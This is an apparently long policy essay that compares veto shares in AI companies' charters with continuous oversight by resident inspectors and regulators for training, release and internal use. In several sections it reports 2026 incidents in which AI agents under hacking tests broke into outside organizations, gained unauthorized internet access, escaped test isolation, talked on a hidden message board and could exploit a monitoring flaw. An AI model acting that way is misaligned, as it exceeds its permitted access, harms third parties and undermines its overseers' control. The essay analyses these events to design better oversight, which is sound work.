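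A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a short piece of text. Tern's model has one trillion parameters. If it learns from 10 trillion tokens, pre-training takes

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}.$$

Tern then puts the model through a long RL stage, which takes another $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. This brings the total to $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, 20% more than the limit. But neither run exceeded the limit on its own, so Tern never had to ask for consent. Tern may not have been trying to avoid the clause, because pre-training and RL are different kinds of work and it's natural to treat them as separate runs.

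Rolls-Royce's articles deal with a similar problem by adding connected sales together. Tern's clause could likewise count all the operations behind a model, whichever run they came from. Tern would then have to report:

- the saved copy that each run started from, so that the holder can trace a model back to its first pre-training run
- the operations that each run used, under a fixed definition
- any computing that reached the model indirectly, for example because an older model wrote some of its training text
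- the plan for the next run, before it starts.

The definition matters a great deal in RL, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose Tern's model learns from one attempt in four. For every token it learns from, it uses eight operations per parameter on writing and six on learning. If the clause counts only the learning, the RL stage comes to about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the model's total falls to $8.6 \times 10^{25}$, back under the limit.

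The reports also have to arrive quickly. If Tern's chips carry out $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second, the RL stage lasts a little over 17 days, and the model passes the limit after about 11.5 days. A monthly report could arrive after the stage had ended.

Tern might also make ten experimental versions of the same pre-trained model, using $2 \times 10^{25}$ further operations for each. Each version would total $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations and need no consent, although Tern would have used $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ on the group. If the clause counted the whole group, the holder would have to deal with many small experiments.

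Even a well-drafted clause leaves much of the problem unsolved. If the holder refuses the RL stage, Tern still has the pre-trained model and can continue training it up to the limit. The clause also doesn't affect internal use, because running a finished model doesn't add to the operations used to train it.

### Two break-ins that began as tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for ways to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack an outside company. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

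Similarly, three Anthropic models broke into three real organizations during evaluations that the company had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
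| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 |

Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face didn't yet know who was behind it either, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had gained unauthorized access to the internet by May 26. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the access and saw an agent using an improvised message board. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the evaluation, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders handling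 the outage didn't realize how significant the message board was. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

An alarm uncovered the break-in on July 19, 54 days after May 26. A shareholder who relied on OpenAI's managers for notice could hardly have known more than they did.

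### What could a holder have refused?

If a government had held a veto share in OpenAI that summer, with consent rights over training runs and evaluations, it could have refused the training runs that began in May and June. But OpenAI's request would have described a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the behavior that caused the trouble developed after training started. OpenAI later found that unauthorized messages between agents became more common as one run went on, which it couldn't have reported in a request to start that run.

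The government could also have refused the hacking test. That would have been a strange choice for a holder worried about hacking, because the test was meant to measure how dangerous the models were. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards so that the result would show what the models could really do.

The advice of June 27 was harder to veto because it left an evaluation running and nobody proposed a new act. A charter could require the company to stop an evaluation after certain alerts unless the veto holder agreed to let it continue, but staff would still have to recognize which alerts were serious.

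The holder's best chance to intervene came on July 7. If a clause had required consent before restarting an evaluation after a security incident, OpenAI would have had to ask the holder. Its managers could truthfully have reported that they had found a vulnerability, blocked it and revoked the agents' passwords. Most holders would probably have consented on that evidence. To learn why they should refuse, they would have needed to talk to the team that saw the message board in May, or to read the agents' records themselves.

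There were many other incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Who stopped the training

Developers can stop training when they want to. Right after OpenAI discovered the break-in, it stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until August 28, and some smaller experiments stayed on hold longer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

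The second pause began around September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defenses, and they found ways to escape their isolated test environments and reach the internet. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on October 23. As of November 18, its policy was to train frontier models without live internet access.

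OpenAI responded faster in September partly because it was watching more closely. Before the Hugging Face break-in, its monitoring had not covered every training and evaluation run in which models used tools. Under rules it announced in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian report, says that the monitoring caught the September incident and that OpenAI can now stop a research job within 35 seconds.

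In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic said on August 14 that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described halting external hacking evaluations and pausing its riskier RL environments for several weeks. KTVU reported that Dario Amodei has also announced a delay in training the company's latest model.

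All these decisions came from people inside the developers, who could see the alerts and knew which runs were active. The US government was only informed. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Managers with inside information may still not use it well. Pausing is expensive, and a competitor may keep going. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that promise in February 2026. An outside holder of a veto share loses less from a delay and could insist on a pause that managers would rather avoid. At the end of September, Florida's attorney general sought a similar pause without a share, asking a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved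 its safeguards. But he was reacting to incidents that OpenAI had already disclosed.

### Turning a run into a series of events

A supporter of veto shares can argue that training is continuous only because nobody has divided it up. The charter could require Tern to stop at set points, show evidence that the run is safe, and get consent before continuing. Each checkpoint would then be a corporate event.

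This is a good argument, and the default supports it. If the holder refuses, the run stops, and Tern keeps a saved copy from which it can continue later. A mistaken refusal delays the run and costs money but doesn't destroy the model. Frequent checkpoints also give the holder bargaining power. Tern would soon need consent again, like Alder Furniture with its yearly bond issues, so it would have a reason to keep its promises about safety staff or monitoring.

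OpenAI has proposed something close to this for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, each document would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

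One claim in Tern's safety case might be that agents in a run cannot reach the internet. The evidence would include a list of every connection out of the training machines and the results of attempts to break out. The team would also have to explain what would happen if the claim were false, for example how quickly a monitor would detect this and who would stop the run.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's guidelines, describes the procedure:

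1. The training team writes a case covering the model's behavior, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

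The run also pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and auditors would have access to the case.

A consent right over training is therefore workable enough for OpenAI to propose one, but the company's own executives hold it. Tern's charter could add the holder of the veto share as another approver, with the right to read the case and the dissenting report. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues for many veto points at different levels, ideally including the board and the technical staff. He also doubts that even the full procedure would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

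OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. An outside approver would face the same difficulty. If OpenAI had written a safety case for its hacking test in June, it might have included the claim that the agents couldn't reach the internet, which had been false for weeks. A dissenting employee who knew what the internal team had seen could have exposed the error, but a minister who read only the safety case would probably have missed it.

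American agencies have recommended a looser version of the same idea. On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they advise developers to start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. A restart would then be a formal decision, which it apparently wasn't on July 7, but management would still make it.

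### What happens between checkpoints

An early version of OpenAI's risk policy called for evaluations at least every time a model's effective training computing doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. "Effective" computing also accounts for better methods. Ignoring that adjustment, if Tern had to stop at each doubling, a model checked at $10^{26}$ operations would have had its previous check at $5 \times 10^{25}$. Half of its training would take place between those two checks, which would take about two weeks on Tern's chips.

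Checkpoints at fixed intervals have a similar weakness. Suppose they come every *L* days and a dangerous episode lasts *d* days, starting at a random time. If *d* is less than *L*, the chance that the whole episode falls between two checkpoints is

$$1 - \frac{d}{L}.$$

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days.

| Days between checkpoints | Chance that a three-day episode falls between them | Requests per year for one continuous run |
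|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 12 |
| 7 | 57% | 52 |
| 3.5 | 14% | 104 |
| 1 | 0% | 365 |

With daily checkpoints, no such episode could start and finish unexamined, but 365 requests a year for every run would overload the holder. A checkpoint during an episode also helps only if the reviewer notices what is going on.

Good records reduce the problem. OpenAI's guidelines call for records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards, so a reviewer at the next checkpoint could discover an episode that had already ended. The holder could then refuse to let the run continue. That might prevent a second break-in, but it wouldn't take back the private data that agents had copied in the first one.

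Internal use has even fewer natural stopping points. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. A charter could require consent before Tern opens a model to all its staff, much as OpenAI tested Astra before wider internal use. But if 2,000 employees then each gave the model 20 tasks a day, no holder could approve all 40,000 daily tasks one at a time. Tern could ask for renewed consent every three months, but the holder would then be judging about 2.5 million tasks from the past quarter's working days, and would need access to the records.

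OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small-scale example from that year. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions and then restored limited access. A veto holder who had reviewed the original test results would have had no reason to refuse, because the failures appeared only once employees were using the model.

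## Choosing between a veto and continuous oversight

OpenAI noticed the failures in its long-task model because its staff were watching the model work. An outsider can do the same only with standing rights inside the company. Under continuous oversight, a supervising body has standing rights to information, inspection and correction, and doesn't wait for the company to ask permission before using them. American nuclear power plants have operated under this kind of supervision for decades.

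### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began stationing inspectors at plants in 1978. Its practice has long been to keep at least two at every site. In 2025 the country had 94 working reactors at 54 sites, so this takes at least 108 inspectors. The NRC limits each inspector to seven years at one plant to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

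Federal rules require a plant's operator to give these inspectors office space and the same immediate access to the site as its own employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors watch the control room, read maintenance records and check repairs. The operator must also report problems without being asked. It has one hour to tell the NRC that it has declared an emergency, and four or eight hours for many lesser events. If the operator breaks the rules, the NRC can order it to correct the problem, fine it more than $300,000 a day for each violation, or shut the reactor down.

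In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. A veto could not have stopped the sleeping, because it was not a decision submitted for approval. The reactors stayed off for about two years while the company changed how it ran them. The order also gave the NRC a new veto, because the company now needed permission to restart.

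An AI supervisor with the same powers could have kept OpenAI's hacking tests switched off in early July 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the supervisor would have needed an inspector who knew about the agents' message board and understood why it mattered.

### Europe's powers since August 2026

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The highest fine for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover (IT之家, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3%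 营业额*), which would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in sales.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. These tools matter because the office has no resident inspectors, so an employee of the developer may be the first person able to tell it about a problem.

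In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins that began as tests, because the Commission considered their voluntary statements insufficient, according to Euronews, cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. On November 6 it sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

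The Hugging Face break-in had been over for 116 days, and the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. Its enforcement powers began only 20 days after the break-in, which explains part of the delay. Even so, oversight through a right to ask questions is much slower than oversight by an on-site inspector.

The office's authority over tests is also uncertain. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official argued the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If courts accept this view, the office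 could investigate a break-in afterwards but might have no right to inspect the test beforehand.

By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges the Commission to use its full range of powers if the answers are unsatisfactory. The letter also notes that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Without that capacity, the office has to rely on developers' own accounts, much as a veto holder relies on a notice written by the company.

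### State laws and voluntary promises in the US

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk and a report when they release a new frontier model, but the state can't refuse the release. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A release veto wouldn't cover that internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

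SB 53's definition of a critical incident leaves a large gap, because it covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If somebody stole Tern's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, Tern might not have to report the theft under that rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) names both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as the start of a common approach that a federal law should build on. It also calls for a stronger CAISI, the federal center that tests models.

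On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A developer that follows it may well find its own problems sooner, but the government gets no inspector and no right to see the auditor's evidence.

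Embedded evaluators are closer to the nuclear model. In September, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the developers. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator at OpenAI in May could have asked engineers about the message board while the agents were still using it. But the pledges alone don't let an evaluator stop a run, and a developer that only promised access can withdraw it.

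| Arrangement | Gate or continuous | Can it compel? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Continuous for models on the market | Yes, including withdrawal and fines | Requests for information since August 24, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A report at release, then continuous reporting | Yes, through fines | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Continuous reporting | Yes, through fines | Starts January 1, 2027 |
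| White House accord | Continuous, but inside the company | No | Signed on September 29, 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuous | No | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 |

None of these is a check that a developer must pass before releasing a model. The June executive order's voluntary review comes closest, because a request for review can be hard to refuse, as Washington's delay of GPT-5.6 shows.

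### Supervisors can fail too

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through the steel of the reactor's lid over several years. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a steel lining about a centimeter thick held back the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors at the plant and the power to close it. In late 2001, its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year for an inspection, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. A supervisor with access and legal power may therefore still fail to act, just as the holder of a veto may fail to use it.

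AI inspectors would also face far more material than a few people can read. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which its models had got into other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. Suppose that each incident took place in a single run and that an inspector had picked *n* of 140,000 runs at random. The chance of finding at least one of the three is about

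$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{140{,}000}\right)^3.$$

Reading 1,000 runs at random would give the inspector about a 2% chance of finding such a rare event, and an even chance would require reading about 29,000. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find rare events. The supervisor would need either software that searches every record or alerts from the developer's own monitoring, with a right to test whether that monitoring works.

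If CAISI put two inspectors in each of the six companies that signed the accord, at an assumed $300,000 a year per inspector, it would spend $3.6 million a year, more than a third of its $10 million budget. The NRC recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, and a law could charge AI developers fees too. Hiring inspectors is probably harder than funding them, because the developers are competing for the same experts and because a model in training changes much more from week to week than a reactor does.

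Supporters of veto shares can also point out that governments repeal rules. The Commerce Department dropped its export control on weights two days before companies had to comply, whereas a company can't delete a veto from its charter without the holder's agreement. This is an advantage if the holder is an independent foundation, but a weaker one if the holder is a government. A minister can waive a veto with a signature, as the British government did at Britoil, while repealing a statute usually takes a vote in parliament. A statute may therefore last longer than a government's veto, though an agency's rule may not.

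A regulator can also act as a gatekeeper. The NRC requires a license before a reactor can run, then sends inspectors to monitor it. A license has the same weaknesses as a veto over release, but the NRC keeps its authority over a reactor after approving it.

Secrecy is a danger with either instrument. In *Locked Down*, Leicht says the administration refused in August to publish its framework for access to frontier models, and he worries that political appointees or intelligence agencies will end up controlling the technology. A minister with a veto and a regulator with secret criteria would both be hard to hold to account.

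### Half of the shares

Several American proposals would give the public a stake in AI companies. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership spread AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. The two questions need separate answers because a shareholding can pay its owner a lot without giving it much control.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both a veto and continuous oversight. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales hand over 50% of their stock to a public fund. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt Americans and to push for policies that help them, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office. One member would represent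 expertise in AI safety, according to a summary of the bill titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a newspaper article published before the bill came out, Sanders also promised the government equal representation on each company's board. The bill's summary mentions the voting shares but not the board seats.

With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block a merger, but it would need at least one vote from somebody else to pass its own proposal. Directors holding half the board seats would be in the same position. They could stop the board from approving a budget, but they couldn't order better monitoring of training runs without winning over one of the other directors.

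Half of the shares may also carry much less than half of the votes. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, a single founders' share has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the fund took half of all the other voting shares, it would have about 25% of the votes, and the founders could outvote it on those matters. The summary applies the tax in proportion to all of a company's equity, but it doesn't explain how a government would take half of one share.

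The fund's payouts could weaken its control further. It would pay out 5% of its value every year. If it held $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or more than $1,000 for each American. If the companies paid few dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money. A 50% stake would fall to 47.5% after the first payment, so the fund could no longer block a merger by itself. After ten payments, the stake would be about 30%.

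The commission would have to balance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. It would also face the same conflict of interest as a government with a 5% stake in OpenAI, on a much larger scale. If a long pause in training cut the fund's value by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion on paper, and the next dividend would be about $100 lower for each person.

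In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes the bill's prospects harder to judge.

### Five percent, or no votes at all

OpenAI's proposal that leading developers each give up a 5% stake is mainly about money. Altman and his colleagues suggested putting the shares in funds like Alaska's, which pays dividends to the state's residents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Five percent of the votes can't block anything by itself, but the public could still profit, as the Intel deal shows. The government's $8.9 billion investment in Intel peaked at $61 billion and later fell to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration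 stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

A company may also expect something in return for a voluntary gift. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by supporters of the Sanders bill, goes further and calls voluntary deals with single companies a form of corruption. No public evidence shows that OpenAI offered the stake in exchange for lighter rules, but the suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI made the proposal while the government was restricting its releases.

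The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier support both of the senator's aims but would pursue them separately. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government with shares in AI companies would want to protect the shares' value. They point out that Norway's wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but has not made them noticeably greener. They would raise the money through taxes, such as one on the energy that data centers use. They would seek influence through a "public option", a model built by public institutions that private companies would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model they praise for its transparency.

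The tax would separate the money from the control, but the public option seems a weak way to supervise anyone. Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance. It might win customers who care about copyright or privacy, but it wouldn't show anyone what OpenAI's agents are doing during a test. They do present the public option as a complement to regulation, which would still have to provide the supervision.

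R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes even small stakes because it expects governments to use them for political control. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, and then used its votes to keep double voting rights for long-term shareholders like itself. At Airbus, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. R Street also fears that a government with shares in an AI company would influence what the company's models tell people.

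These examples show that governments do use their shares, often to protect jobs. They don't show that government ownership always ruins a company, and R Street accepts that Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing. The article also calls ordinary equity stakes "golden shares", although France won at Renault by buying more votes. A narrow veto over selling a company would give a government much less room to interfere with a model's answers than half the seats on the company's board would. But a veto that narrow also couldn't be used to improve safety.

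American Action Forum's *AI* warns that if the government held board seats at every large developer, its directors would have a reason to manage the whole industry instead of helping one company compete. A regulator also learns competing companies' secrets, which helps it compare their safety measures, but unlike a director, it doesn't vote on their budgets and products.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts public stakes but would remove most of their power. A separate fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and would normally take no board seats. Independent regulators and courts would enforce safety rules on every company, including those the state partly owns. By leaving safety to them, Kalash in effect concedes that the stake does nothing for it. The arrangement is the cleanest way to share the profits, but a government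 that depended on the fund's income could still press its regulators to be lenient.

IELP Blog's *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) doubts that more public ownership would be more democratic, because a few government experts making technical decisions in private is bureaucratic control. It prefers detailed legislation. A legislature debates such rules in public, and courts can review how an agency applies them. Public debate and court review are harder to arrange for boardroom votes.

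### A veto to stop a company from leaving its supervisor

A company that dislikes its supervisor may try to move out of reach, and a veto can block the move, which inspectors can't easily do. Suppose a law gives inspectors access to Tern's training runs, and Tern's board plans to move the company's legal home abroad, together with the subsidiary that owns its models. The inspectors may learn of the plan early, but the law may give them no power over where a company is based.

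Bernie Sanders's bill would keep taxing a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies offshore anyway. The EU's rules instead apply to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. But a developer could avoid those rules by using a model only inside the company, in a country without similar ones.

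Tern's charter could close part of this gap with another clause:

> Without the prior written consent of the holder of the veto share, the Company may not (a) move its legal home or headquarters to another country; (b) transfer a frontier model, or the business of training one, to any person outside the supervisor's authority; (c) divide itself or merge with another company; or (d) remove or reduce the supervisor's rights of access under this charter.

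This clause does well on the five questions. Each act needs a formal decision, the supervisor can warn the holder while the board is still considering it, and a refusal leaves Tern as it was, with its inspectors still in place. That is a much better outcome than the result of refusing to let Alder sell a failing sawmill, because someone at Tern can already order improvements.

Paragraph (d) of Tern's charter would still require the company to give the inspectors access if the legislature repealed the statute, as long as somebody kept paying them. The paragraph couldn't preserve the state's power to fine Tern, because a company's charter can't create public penalties. If the government that wanted the repeal also held the share, it could agree to remove the paragraph, so a foundation with a duty to preserve independent inspection would be a safer holder.

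Tern could also leave gradually. It could keep its legal home and headquarters but hire its next 500 researchers abroad and train its next model in a data center there. If Tern itself employed the researchers and owned the model, it might never transfer anything to an outsider. The supervisor could notice the shift from Tern's reports on staff and computing, but the veto holder could refuse only the steps that the clause names. A law covering the company's training anywhere in the world would limit this more than the veto, if the foreign country let the inspectors in.

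### Matching the instrument to the decision

For the six decisions in the table, the choice between a veto and continuous oversight depends mostly on whether somebody must propose the act and whether a late response can undo the harm. Where a decision calls for both, the supervisor should have a duty to tell the veto holder what it learns.

| Decision | Instrument that fits | Information it needs | Main failure |
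|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Veto share | The merger or sale agreement, before anyone completes it | A license and mass hiring replace the sale |
| Relocation or restructuring | Veto share, to keep the company under its supervisor | Advance notice of changes in legal home, headquarters and group structure | Staff and computing move abroad gradually |
| Weight transfer | Veto over licenses, new sites and publication; inspected security duties against theft | A register of copies, and the owner of every site | A copy leaves before anyone can respond |
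| Release | Consent above a capability threshold, with a supervisor able to recall the model | Full test results, and access with and without safeguards | The threshold misses a danger, or reviews pile up |
| Training | Continuous oversight with power to halt a run; consent at checkpoints and before restarts after an incident | Live alerts, agents' records and total computing use | Inspectors see a warning but don't recognize it |
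| Internal use | Continuous oversight; consent only for opening a model to more staff | Records of the model's actions, incident reports and private talks with staff | There is too much activity to check, or the law covers only models on the market |
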